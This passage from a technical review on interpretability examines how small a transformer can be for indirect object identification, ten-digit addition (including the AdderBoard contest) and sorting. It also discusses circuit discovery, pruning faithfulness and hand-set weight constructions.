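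The circuit works by detecting duplicate names, so GPT-2 small should make more errors when both names are repeated. When an extra sentence mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John.

### Training the smallest models

Adhikari asked how small a transformer can be if it learns only this task. Each sentence is reduced to six tokens: a start marker (BOS), two different names, one of those names again, a marker called MID, and the unrepeated name, which the model must give as its answer. There are six names, so there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 possible sequences.

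The models have a width of 8 and positional embeddings, but no MLP or layer normalization. A layer has the same number of parameters with one head or two, because a single head uses vectors of eight entries and two heads use vectors of four entries each.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | About 1/6 probability for each of the six names |
| 1 | 1 | About 1/2 for each of the two names in the sequence |
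| 1 | 2 | 100% correct |
| 2 | 1 | Also solves the task |

The zero-layer model's prediction depends only on MID, so it can do no better than chance. The single head spreads its attention almost evenly and copies the tokens it attends to, which rules out the four absent names but leaves the other two nearly tied.

In the two-head model, the heads divide the work. Adhikari projected each head's output onto the directions for the two names. The first head mostly adds to both names (the "additive" head), while the second mostly raises the right name and lowers the wrong one (the "contrastive" head). With made-up numbers, the input "John Mary John" gives:

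| Name | First head | Second head | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | +3 | +3 | 6 | 98.8% |
| John | +3 | −3 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Each absent name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |

The trained heads' roles are less cleanly separated than in this example, since the second head also adds something to both names. The example also casts doubt on the division of roles, because the contrastive head alone would put Mary first, with a probability of 83%, and the additive head only widens her lead. Adhikari inferred the two roles from projections, attention patterns and the eigenvalues of the weight matrices. Ablating each head in turn would show whether the model needs both.

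When Adhikari gave all names the same averaged embedding, the first head's attention pattern hardly changed, so that head's attention depends mainly on position. The second head seemed to attend to the third name and to whichever of the first two was not repeated. This can be true only on average, because in a one-layer model a name's attention score depends only on that name and its position. The first two names therefore divide attention in the same ratio regardless of which one the third slot repeats.

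Attention averaged over many sequences can still favour the unrepeated name, because each occurrence of a name gets more attention when the name appears only once. Suppose that, before normalization, John has an attention weight of 100 and Mary a weight of 1, wherever they appear. In "John Mary Mary", John gets 98% of the attention, but in "John Mary John", each John gets just under 50%.

### The solution with two layers

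The model with one head in each of two layers works differently. In its first layer, the third name attends more to one of the earlier names than the other, depending on which one it repeats. The second-layer head at MID then reads the result. To see how the second head uses the first layer, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to its queries, values or keys:

| First layer removed from | Fall in accuracy | Sequences out of 60 |
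|---|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% | 60 |
| Values | 93.33% | 56 |
| Keys | 26.67% | 16 |

The model depends most on query and value composition. Random guessing would get about 10 of the 60 sequences right, or 30 if limited to the two candidate names. Without the first layer's contribution to the queries, the model got essentially none right, so the altered queries must have steered it towards wrong answers as well as removing information. The large drop in accuracy shows that the second head relies on the first layer, but it doesn't measure how much each type of composition contributes to the solution.

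Adhikari suggests that training may find composition across two layers more easily than two parallel heads in one layer, because the two-layer model could have learned the one-layer solution but used composition instead. This is one possible interpretation of a single comparison, in which the two-layer model also had more parameters and wider heads.

### What the 60 sequences can show

Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so there was no held-out test. The two-head model has more than 400 weights and saw each sequence thousands of times, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it learned a rule or memorized the answers. The evidence for a rule is that the two heads behave consistently across names. Withholding some pairs of names during training would have tested this directly.

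The template also always puts the repeated name in the same slot, so a head can find it by position alone. In the sentences given to GPT-2 small, the names appear in different positions, and the model first has to find them. Adhikari notes that nobody knows how varied the sentences must be before the two-head circuit stops working.

### One head can solve the task

A single head can solve all 60 sequences with the right weights, so its failure in training doesn't come from the architecture. Adhikari had concluded that one head cannot both identify the right name and copy it.

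Number the names from 1 to 6 and let n be the number of the third name in the sequence. The head adds the following amounts to the score of each name t, before it divides everything by its total attention weight:

- Each of the first two names adds 30 to its own score. A name with number k has an attention weight of k and a value of 30/k, so the product is always 30.
- In the third slot, the attention weight is n/100. The positional embedding of that slot supplies a value of −200t for each name t, so the product is −2nt. The name in the slot also adds 0.3 to its own score.
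- BOS and MID together add t².

The last two items come to

$$t^2 - 2nt = (t-n)^2 - n^2$$

apart from the 0.3. This is lowest when t = n, so the repeated name gets the lowest score of all, and the 30 points keep the absent names from winning. If John is number 2 and Mary number 3, the scores are:

| Input | John | Mary | Best absent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary John | 26.3 | 27 | 12 |
| John Mary Mary | 22 | 21.3 | 0 |

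The correct name scores highest in both cases, and the same inequality holds for every other pair. Dividing by the total weight doesn't change the order, and multiplying all values by a large constant brings the probability arbitrarily close to 1. The weights fit in a width of 8, with one entry for each name, one for the third slot, and one that BOS and MID share.

The method works because the amount of attention on the third slot reveals which name is there, much as the weight on BOS reveals a count in the histogram task. The cutoff between one head and two therefore comes from training, since one head can represent a solution even though the smallest trained solution used two.

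Positional embeddings make the difference. Without them, one head provably fails once there are three names, A, B and C:

1. For "A B B" the model must prefer A to C, and for "C B B" it must prefer C to A. Replacing an A with a C must therefore shift the comparison towards C.
2. For "A A C" it must prefer C to A, and for "A C C" it must prefer A to C. Here, replacing an A with a C must shift the comparison towards A.

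Multiplying by the total attention weight, as in the parity proof, makes each token add a fixed amount to the comparison, so the same replacement can't shift the comparison in opposite directions. A one-layer model therefore needs at least two heads in this version of the task. Adhikari trained a two-head model without positional embeddings, and it reached only about 70% accuracy.

The number of heads needed also depends on how the task is scored. If the model only has to rank Mary above John, and names absent from the prompt don't count, one head is enough even without position information. The head can attend equally to every token and lower the score of each name it reads, so the repeated name loses twice as much as the other.

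### Why the circuit in GPT-2 small is larger

Adhikari argues that GPT-2's circuit may be complicated because the model has to perform many tasks at once, while training on a single task produces a simpler solution. One could test this directly by training the same small model on this task together with others and seeing whether the circuit grows. Adhikari did not run this test, and several other explanations fit the evidence as well.

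One explanation for the larger circuit is that GPT-2 small solves a harder problem, with names in varying positions and sentences of varying length. Another is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout is why the model has the eight backup heads, almost a third of the circuit. The head count also depends on their minimality test, which keeps redundant heads that a search for the smallest faithful circuit would discard.

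Training on one task doesn't guarantee the smallest possible circuit either. Muşat's three 12-layer models learned only chained lookups, yet each used four heads where three are enough. Their circuits all began with a head that links the two tokens of each pair, but differed greatly after that. The models had more layers than the task requires, and training didn't push them to use as few as possible.

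There is some evidence that learning more tasks can force a network to use its parts more efficiently, making its circuits less redundant. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained small networks to compute between one and six logic gates in parallel. The number of different explanations that fitted a network fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. The study counted explanations rather than measuring circuit size, and its networks had no attention, so it bears only indirectly on GPT-2.

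### Many circuits in one network

There may not be a single "smallest circuit". Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, they ran each part on its own and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input. They then found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates.

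When Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, although they left out the densest circuits to save computation. No network had exactly one explanation. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one, and the researchers question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

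Larger models can also contain different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for several circuits that perform indirect object identification. Their method learns which connections, or edges, to keep and penalizes reusing edges from an earlier circuit. Two of the circuits scored 100%. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the model's total, and shared only 96. Across the 20 circuits they collected, only 11 edges appeared in every one.

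Chen and colleagues report that removing the first circuit's edges left 1,193 of the second circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. The second circuit therefore can't replace the first on its own inside the rest of the model. This complicates the paper's conclusion that the model contains several mechanisms that each support the task during normal operation. The paper contrasts these mechanisms with backup heads, which become important only after damage.

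They extracted a three-edge circuit from the 11 shared edges, and it still chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to the values of one head in the eleventh layer, and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the names it attends to.

The way Chen and colleagues tested the circuit helps explain why a head of this kind can find the right answer. They counted an answer as correct if the right name scored higher than the repeated one, regardless of how other words scored. They also set all missing inputs to zero, so the head's keys are the same at every position and it attends evenly. It then lowers the repeated name's score twice and the other name's once, which is the one-head shortcut described above. The three-edge circuit probably works this way, and if so, the head works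 very differently in the full model.

Removing any one of the three edges from the complete model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so testing edges only one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%.

### One mechanism or several?

Two circuits can have different edges and still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The main task was to copy the next token of a repeated sequence, such as "D" after "A B C D ... A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data, and repeated each extraction three times.

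The circuits differed between groups of tokens, and also between repeated runs on the same group. But edges found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The computation still worked when internal activations were swapped between groups.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on a cue. The method correctly found two computations. They conclude that circuit discovery picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges, and that finding different edges does not by itself show that the mechanisms differ. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern in all five Pythia models. They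 did not test indirect object identification, so it remains open whether the low-overlap circuits for that task are also versions of one mechanism.

They also found that the score depends on what counts as part of the circuit. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of a selected component, including those the search discarded. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. The sizes of a 26-head circuit and a three-edge circuit are therefore not directly comparable.

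Even when circuit size is measured in heads, the minimum depends on how it is defined. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) look for the smallest set of heads from which any K heads are enough to restore a given share of the lost performance, where the researcher chooses both K and the share. An exact search would have to consider every subset of heads, about 2 × 10⁴³ for GPT-2 small, so they use random sampling instead. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality. Only the strongest, cardinal minimality, guarantees that a circuit has the smallest possible size, and several circuits may share that size.

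### Circuits found by pruning

Pruning is more informative if the model was built to have simple circuits. Gao and colleagues trained their weight-sparse transformers on Python code, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss when everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average activation.

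The circuit for closing a string with the right type of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Each node is a single neuron or a single entry in a vector, which is much smaller than a head. One neuron in the first MLP detects that a quotation mark is present, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second. Deleting the few nodes in such circuits badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

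Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The full model made those mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about unseen inputs is stronger evidence than a small circuit with a low loss. The researchers' pruning left some unneeded nodes, though, which they had to remove by hand.

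A replication posted in 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits but found that pruning can also produce circuits the model doesn't use. One test changed a pronoun task so that the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit with more than 95% accuracy on this nonsense task, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the original task. With enough components to choose from, pruning can create a behaviour that the full model never had.

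The replication also used a simplified version of indirect object identification. The model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the person named first, "him". The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the person named second. The two rules give different answers only when both people have the same gender.

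In those cases, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Of 100 pruning runs that differed only in their random seed, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. These circuits were small and accurate on the examples used for pruning, but they followed a rule that the full model did not follow.

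## Ten-digit addition: how far the smallest working size has fallen

In indirect object identification, the smallest trained model was larger than the task requires. Ten-digit addition has the same kind of gap, and many people have competed to close it. They measure size in parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights) instead of heads or layers. The contest started in February 2026 with two models that AI coding agents had trained, one with 6,080 parameters and the other with 1,644. By March, a trained model with 57 parameters got every test sum right.

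### Aligning, adding and carrying

To add two numbers, a model has to find the two digits in each column, add them, and carry a 1 to the next column when the total reaches 10.

A fixed format makes matching digits easy to find. If each number has ten digits and is followed by a sign, matching digits are always 11 tokens apart. A positional encoding that repeats every 11 tokens gives them the same code, so a head can find both by position alone.

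Carries are harder because they can travel through many columns. In 5555555555 + 4444444448, the units add up to 13 and every other column adds up to 9, so the carry from the units goes all the way to the front:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 8 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds to billions | 5 + 4 in each | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
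| Ten billions | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

The answer is 10000000003. If the last digit of the second number were 4 instead of 8, the answer would be 09999999999, and all eleven digits would be different. A model that writes the leading digit first therefore has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything.

A model that writes the units first needs only one carry at a time. It can work out that carry from the digit it has just written, because a column produces a carry exactly when its two digits add up to more than the digit written below them. For example, if the tens digits are 5 and 4 and the digit written below them is 0, there is a carry into the hundreds, because 9 is more than 0. The model makes a new pass for each digit and can read the digits it has already written, so a longer chain of carries needs no extra layers.

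### The AdderBoard challenge

The contest began when Dimitris Papailiopoulos gave the coding agents Claude Code and Codex the same prompt, asking each to train the smallest possible transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters and Codex produced one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened the problem to everyone as the AdderBoard challenge.

A model qualifies for AdderBoard if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 random sums exactly right. It must contain self-attention and write its answer one token at a time. The code that runs it must be generic and can't align the digits or track carries itself. AdderBoard ranks models with trained weights, which must come from a general learning method, separately from those with hand-set weights, which are constructions in the sense used for the other tasks.

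The 99% threshold doesn't guarantee that a model can handle long carry chains. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, estimates that a method that reads three columns at a time would reach 99.5% and pass. That figure fits a single digit of the answer, but the challenge requires all eleven to be right. Suppose a model looks at a fixed number of lower columns and assumes there is no carry if they all add up to 9. On random ten-digit sums, its exact-match accuracy would be:

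| Lower columns the model looks at | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% |
| 2 | 96.4% |
| 3 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 99.97% |

Liu's method looks at two lower columns and would fail the test. A version that looked at three would pass, even though it would still get 5555555555 + 4444444448 wrong. The test includes ten special cases, among them the longest carry chains, but ten sums out of 10,010 can't bring a model with 99.7% accuracy below the threshold.

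### The records

The trained record fell quickly:

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Accuracy | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | 2 | 16 | 100% | Claude Code's first model |
| 1,644 | 1 | – | 99.04% | Codex's model, with pairs of digits as single tokens |
| 777 | 1 | 7 | 99.69% | Shared embeddings, easier sums first |
| 311 | 1 | 4 | 99.999% | Low-rank matrices, shared keys and values |
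| 62 | 1 | 3 | 100% | Ten digit embeddings computed from three numbers |
| 57 | 1 | 5 | 100% | One matrix used in three places |

All but the last come from the April 2026 listing, which ranks entries by size and doesn't date them. The 57-parameter model is from March but isn't in that listing. It appears to be the smallest trained model published so far. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes how it was developed with Claude's help.

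Hand-set models are much smaller. Those in the April listing have between 10 and 197 parameters, all with accuracy at or near 100%. In October, Ganesan (2026) reported in *Infinity Machine* a five-parameter model that an AI agent had designed from the rules in eight minutes. It has one layer with two heads, uses a positional encoding that repeats every 11 tokens, and passes carries through its output. It got all 10,010 test sums right.

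The trained record was about six times as large as the hand-set record in April and is about eleven times as large now. Zarechnev gives a ratio of only 1.43, by comparing the 57-parameter model with a 40-parameter hand-set design. The true gap could be more than elevenfold, because a smaller hand-set model may exist.

### Adding without carries: a hand-set design

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains a hand-set model with 36 parameters that never computes a carry. It adds up the two numbers as whole quantities and then reads off the digits, leading digit first. It has two layers and works as follows:

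1. The embedding stores each digit's value in one entry of its vector. Other entries mark the start of the input, the plus sign and the equals sign.
2. A first-layer head computes a power of ten for every position. It uses ALiBi, a positional scheme that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. With the right slope, the weight on a marker falls by a factor of ten with each token after it. The scale starts again at the plus sign and at the equals sign, where it also becomes negative.
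3. Multiplying each digit by its scale gives its contribution to the total. Digits of the two input numbers count as positive, and answer digits already written count as negative.
4. A second-layer head attends evenly to all positions and averages the contributions. The average is proportional to the part of the sum that the model still has to write.
5. The MLP compares this remainder with every possible next digit, and the closest match gets the highest score.

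For 47 + 85, the contributions add up to 40 + 7 + 80 + 5 = 132. The model compares the remainder with 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, because the nearest of these identifies the digit before the decimal point:

| Written so far | Remainder | In units of the next place | Nearest value | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 132 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 32 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 13 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 and 2.5 tie | 2, rounding up |

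Averaging divides a sum by the number of positions, N, so the result shrinks as the sequence gets longer. The model corrects for this by computing 1/N and scaling the candidate digits by it. It also uses a version of softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which lets the weight on a marker keep falling by a factor of ten instead of being rescaled at every position.

The design needs 64-bit numbers because a single entry must hold the whole sum, which can have eleven digits, too many for 32-bit numbers. The designer doubts that training could find this solution, partly because its very large output scores would make training unstable.

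### What counts as a parameter

The designer's count of 36 parameters leaves out identity matrices, which copy a vector unchanged. The same model has 95 parameters if every nonzero weight is counted. The designer suggests that a few more changes to the design and the counting could bring the total down to about 12.

AdderBoard also excludes fixed positional encodings from its parameter count, though it includes learned ones, and it counts weights used in several places only once. Zarechnev's 57-parameter model benefits from both rules. Its positional encoding is a fixed spiral with no learned numbers. One matrix of ten weights produces the attention values, forms the second half of the MLP and helps to compute the output scores, where three separate matrices would have 30 weights. The ten digit embeddings are evenly spaced points on a circle, so they need only three parameters, which are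 a radius, a starting angle and a step.

The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest that counts parameters more strictly. According to *About the Addition Competition*, the count includes frozen weights as well as trained ones, and most fixed tables stored with the model. Zarechnev's model has ten frozen numbers, four for the spiral and six zeros for the positions of two special tokens. Under Paradigm's rules, storing them as weights would raise the total from 57 to 67.

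Neither contest's rules limit the precision of each parameter, so a model can have few parameters and still need very exact ones. At the smallest sizes, the parameter count also depends on which values are treated as part of the code rather than the model. After designing the five-parameter model, Ganesan's agents reduced the count to one by writing four of the weights into the code as constants. Ganesan then counted such constants as parameters, which brought the total back to five.

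### The cliff near 800 parameters

Papailiopoulos reports that several researchers saw a "parameter cliff", a sharp change in accuracy at about 800 parameters, but gives no accuracy figures for models on either side. Addition does not seem to need that many parameters, since 17 of the 19 trained models in the April listing are smaller.

Many of these models use low-rank factorization, replacing a matrix with the product of two thinner ones. A 7 × 14 matrix has 98 weights. The product of a 7 × 3 matrix and a 3 × 14 matrix has 21 + 42 = 63, though it can't represent every 7 × 14 matrix. Other models share weights between their parts or train on short numbers before long ones.

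A model with shared or low-rank weights is a special case of an ordinary model with the same width and number of layers, so the ordinary model can represent the same solution. By a rough count, an ordinary model with the shape of the 311-parameter entry (width 4, one head and 8 hidden units) has fewer than 400 parameters, including learned positions. An ordinary transformer with well under 800 parameters can therefore add ten-digit numbers, and the cliff must come from how people trained these models rather than a limit of the architecture.

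The smallest working width has also fallen. Claude Code trained models of increasing size and found a sudden improvement at width 16. Several teams later settled on width 7, which Papailiopoulos calls the best choice for early trained models. The 311-parameter model then worked at width 4, and the 62-parameter model at width 3.

Zarechnev found that a restriction can fail in a larger model and work in a smaller one. At width 6, with 170 parameters, using the same normalization weights throughout the model cut accuracy to 61.5%, and a stricter low-rank limit on the attention output cut it to 0.08%. At width 5, both restrictions worked. Abandoning them after the failures at width 6 would have made the smallest trained size seem much larger than it is.

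Some of Zarechnev's own conclusions also depend on failed runs. A model with one hidden unit in its MLP reached only 60% per-token accuracy, and Zarechnev concludes that detecting carries requires two. But the run shows only that this training recipe failed with one unit, and a different recipe might succeed.

### A curriculum that changed which seeds succeed

Changes to Zarechnev's curriculum, the schedule of which sums the model sees and when, provide the clearest evidence for the role of training. Long carry chains are very rare in random sums, so a model trained on random sums gets little practice with them. *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer* describes a small model that learned single carries first, then chains of two, and so on up to the longest in its training data.

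Zarechnev at first made 30% of the training sums carry-heavy and removed them once the model got more than 90% of tokens right. With a higher share, this rule caused a cycle in which accuracy rose, the carry-heavy sums were removed, accuracy fell, and they returned. The new curriculum starts with 80% carry-heavy sums and reduces their share on a fixed schedule.

About one seed in ten succeeded at 75 parameters with the old curriculum, while three out of three succeeded at 74 with the new one. Zarechnev describes this as an increase from about 10% to 100% of seeds, but three runs are too few to establish a rate of 100%. If the true rate were 37%, three successes in a row would happen about one time in 20. Three things changed at once (the share of carry-heavy sums, how that share falls during training, and one detail of the embedding), so the comparison doesn't show which helped most.

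Luck is still an implausible explanation for the improvement, since at the old success rate of 10%, three successes in a row would happen only once in 1,000 tries. The improvement would also move the cutoff in a typical sweep. At the old rate, someone who tried five seeds would see them all fail 59% of the time and might conclude that the model was too small.

In a typical run, the model first got 50 to 70% of tokens right but almost no complete sums. After roughly 20,000 to 40,000 steps, exact-match accuracy jumped to over 90% within a few thousand steps. If a run stopped before the jump, the model would appear unable to learn the task. The 57-parameter model made this jump at step 44,000 of 60,000. Zarechnev lists only one seed known to work at that size.

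### One layer or two

Papailiopoulos also reports that one layer beats two when trained models have the same number of parameters. The page gives no measurements, but 18 of the 19 trained entries in the April listing have one layer. This is probably because a second layer uses parameters that could widen the first. The extra depth is probably also unnecessary, since a model that writes the units digit first can pass carries through its output.

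Zarechnev's account of carries is inconsistent. Zarechnev writes that a one-layer model must predict them from the input digits because it hasn't yet written the earlier answer digits. But the model writes the units first, so those digits are already available. Elsewhere, Zarechnev reports that the 57-parameter model, unlike the larger versions, does pass carries through its output. If so, using one matrix in three places changed the algorithm as well as the size.

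Writing the leading digit first makes depth more useful, at least in training. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a one-layer model with three heads that adds five-digit numbers in this order. To write the thousands digit, it combines three facts:

- One head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry.
- Another checks whether the hundreds digits add up to less than 9, exactly 9, or at least 10.
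- The last checks whether the tens digits add up to at least 10.

These facts have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP has memorized the right digit for each combination, but they did not test this. They tested the heads by replacing each one's output with its average. On sums without carries, this raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7 for the head that adds the digits, but only to 0.08 for either of the others.

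The method checks only the next two lower columns for a carry. In 00445 + 00555, the hundreds and tens each add up to 9, so the model misses the carry that starts in the units and reaches the thousands. It writes 000000 instead of 001000. If every digit used this method, the model would get 98.7% of random five-digit sums right, close to the 99% that later work reports for it.

Quirke and Barez trained models successfully with two, three and four heads, so they found no cutoff in that range, but the heads divided the work differently. With two heads, one attended to several pairs of digits. With three, each head had its own pattern. With four, two heads attended to the same digits, and removing either one increased the loss, so they seemed to share one job. The number of heads in a successful model therefore doesn't show how many steps its algorithm has.

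### What deeper models changed

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, tried to fix the failure on long carries. One layer with four or five heads didn't help, nor did two layers with two heads each. Adding more sums with long carries to the training data sped up training but did not lower the final loss. Two layers with three heads each was the smallest configuration that made a large difference.

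The successful models use a rule that can leave a carry undecided. Each column gets a 1 if its digits add up to at least 10, a 0 if at most 8, and a U (uncertain) if exactly 9. The units column can't receive a carry, so it is never uncertain. The rule combines two neighbouring columns into a single value by keeping the higher column's value unless that is U, in which case it uses the lower column's value.

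For 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are both U and the units are 1. Combining the hundreds and tens gives U, and combining that with the units gives 1. The model has determined that the answer starts with 1 before writing any digits.

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 made fewer than ten mistakes on a million test questions. Of these, the 27 that could add all contained the parts the algorithm requires, though in different heads. In one five-digit model, keeping only the 48 of 152 components identified as useful preserved 94% of its accuracy, while random sets of the same size preserved none. The researchers also swapped activations between questions in four models and showed that changing only the carry changed the expected answer digit. They could not show that any single head picks out the column that decides the carry.

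Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a clearer division of work between the layers of two-layer models in which every position can attend to the whole input. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. The second layer's attention determines which columns receive a carry, and its MLP adds the 1. Kruthoff found the same division in small models that generate text from left to right.

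It would be easy to conclude that long carries need a second layer, but one layer with one head can handle them in principle. Let $x_j$ and $y_j$ be the digits in column j, counting from 0 at the units. To write the digit in column i, the head attends to that column and all lower ones, with weights that fall by a factor of ten per column:

$$v_i = \sum_{j \le i} 10^{\,j-i}\,(x_j + y_j)$$

The correct digit is the last one before the decimal point. For 555 + 448, the hundreds column gives 9 + 0.9 + 0.13 = 10.03, so the digit is 0. The thousands column gives 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.013 = 1.003, so the digit is 1. Any leftover attention goes to a token with a value of zero, which keeps the scale the same for every column. A wide enough MLP can then turn $v_i$ into the digit. For five-digit numbers, the model has to distinguish 0.99999 from 1, and 32-bit numbers are precise enough for this.

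If we ignore layer normalization, the cutoff at two layers and three heads therefore comes from training. Training can find at least part of this pattern in a different architecture. When Liu replaced attention with short convolutions, the 181-parameter model learned weights for neighbouring columns in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100.

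## Sorting: two algorithms in models of the same size

Sorting was the exception when Weiss and colleagues tested transformers close to the sizes their RASP programs predicted. Their sorting program needs two layers, but a one-layer model was almost as accurate as a two-layer one. Later experiments trained two-layer models on sorting even though one layer was enough. Only some of the trained models used the second layer, and this made a large difference on longer lists.

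### One layer where the program uses two

The RASP program sorts in two steps. In the first layer, each position counts the tokens smaller than its own, which gives its token's position in the sorted output. In "c a b", two tokens are smaller than "c", so "c" belongs in position 2, counting from 0. (Among equal tokens, earlier ones count as smaller.) In the second layer, each position attends to the token that belongs there and copies it. The predicted size is two layers with one head each.

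Weiss and colleagues measured an average per-token accuracy of 99.8% at this size, 99.0% with one layer, and 99.9% with one layer and twice the heads and width. The first one-layer model made five times as many errors as the model of the predicted size, but doubling its heads and width made it more accurate than that model, so the task doesn't need more than one layer.

The one-layer models spread their attention fairly evenly, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that the models were counting tokens. There were only 100 possible tokens, so one head could count how often each occurred, and the model could then compute the output at every position without attending to the others again. In "b a c a", "a" occurs twice and "b" and "c" occur once each, so positions 0 and 1 get "a", position 2 gets "b" and position 3 gets "c".

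Qi and Zhong, in a write-up from a 2023 machine-learning bootcamp, worked out how a similar model does this without an MLP. They trained one layer with one head to sort up to ten digits and output the whole list at once. For position k, counting from 0, the model gives each possible answer x a score close to

$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \min(0,\, a_i - x) + (k + \tfrac12)\,x$$

where the $a_i$ are the numbers in the list. The head attends almost evenly to the numbers, which produces the sum, and attends more to BOS at later positions, which produces the last term. For the list 5, 2, 5 the scores are:

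| Possible answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −3 | 2 |
| Position 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Position 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 9 | 5 |

The score rises until more than k numbers in the list are less than or equal to x, which first happens when x is the right answer.

This method needs enough width for every possible token, and the models in the RASP sweep had a width of 256 for 100 tokens. For the related task of counting one token, *When Can Transformers Count to n?* proves that evenly averaged embeddings give exact counts if the width is at least the alphabet size. If the alphabet is at least twice the width, some inputs produce errors that grow with the square root of the length. A much larger alphabet might therefore have made the second layer useful, but Weiss and colleagues compared model sizes for sorting with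 only one alphabet size.

Checking whether a list is in order can take more heads than sorting it. One head can sort a string of bits by counting. But van Doornmalen, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformer Heads Looking for Order* that a one-layer model of fixed size needs two heads to decide whether all the 0s come before all the 1s in strings of every length. One head finds the last 0, the other finds the first 1, and the MLP checks that they are neighbours. With one head, the model can test only a fixed number of linear inequalities in the bits, and longer strings need more.

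### Writing one number at a time

A model that writes the sorted list one number at a time can use a different method. Its input includes the number it wrote last, so it only has to find the next larger one. Qi and Zhong found this method in a one-layer model trained on lists without repeats. Its head attended to numbers larger than the last one written, and most strongly to the smallest of those.

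Repeated numbers make sorting harder because the next number may equal the current one. On lists with repeats, a model of this kind sorted only 98.6% of random lists correctly and seemed to mix searching with counting. When Qi and Zhong stopped the head's query from depending on the last number written, accuracy rose to 100%. They suggest that the model learned to search because searching is easier to start learning, even though counting works better here.

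Sorting by several features at once can produce a cutoff in depth. Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, trained models to sort items by shape, then colour, then texture. They trained on lists of 5 to 25 items and tested on 26 to 50, with roughly equal parameter counts:

| Layers | Heads per layer | Item accuracy on longer lists |
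|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 76.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 91.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 99.6% |

The way these models represent items helps explain the difference. An item's embedding is the sum of separate vectors for its features, so a first-layer attention score is also a sum of separate parts. Suppose the current item has shape 1 and colour 2. Among items of colour 3, the head should score shape 1 above shape 2, but among items of colour 1, it should score shape 2 above shape 1, because the item with shape 1 and colour 1 comes before the current item. Each shape adds the same amount to the score whatever the colour, so one head can't rank the items correctly, though an MLP might still recover the answer from a mixture of items. In the two-layer models, the first head attended to items of the same shape as the current one, and the second attended almost entirely to the next item.

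### What happens without the second layer

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues studied sorting by a single value in models with one more layer than the task needs (*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, 2026). Each model had two layers with one head each, MLPs, a causal mask and no positional encodings. It received 16 different numbers in random order, followed by a separator, and then wrote them from smallest to largest. All the models they analysed sorted lists of this length perfectly.

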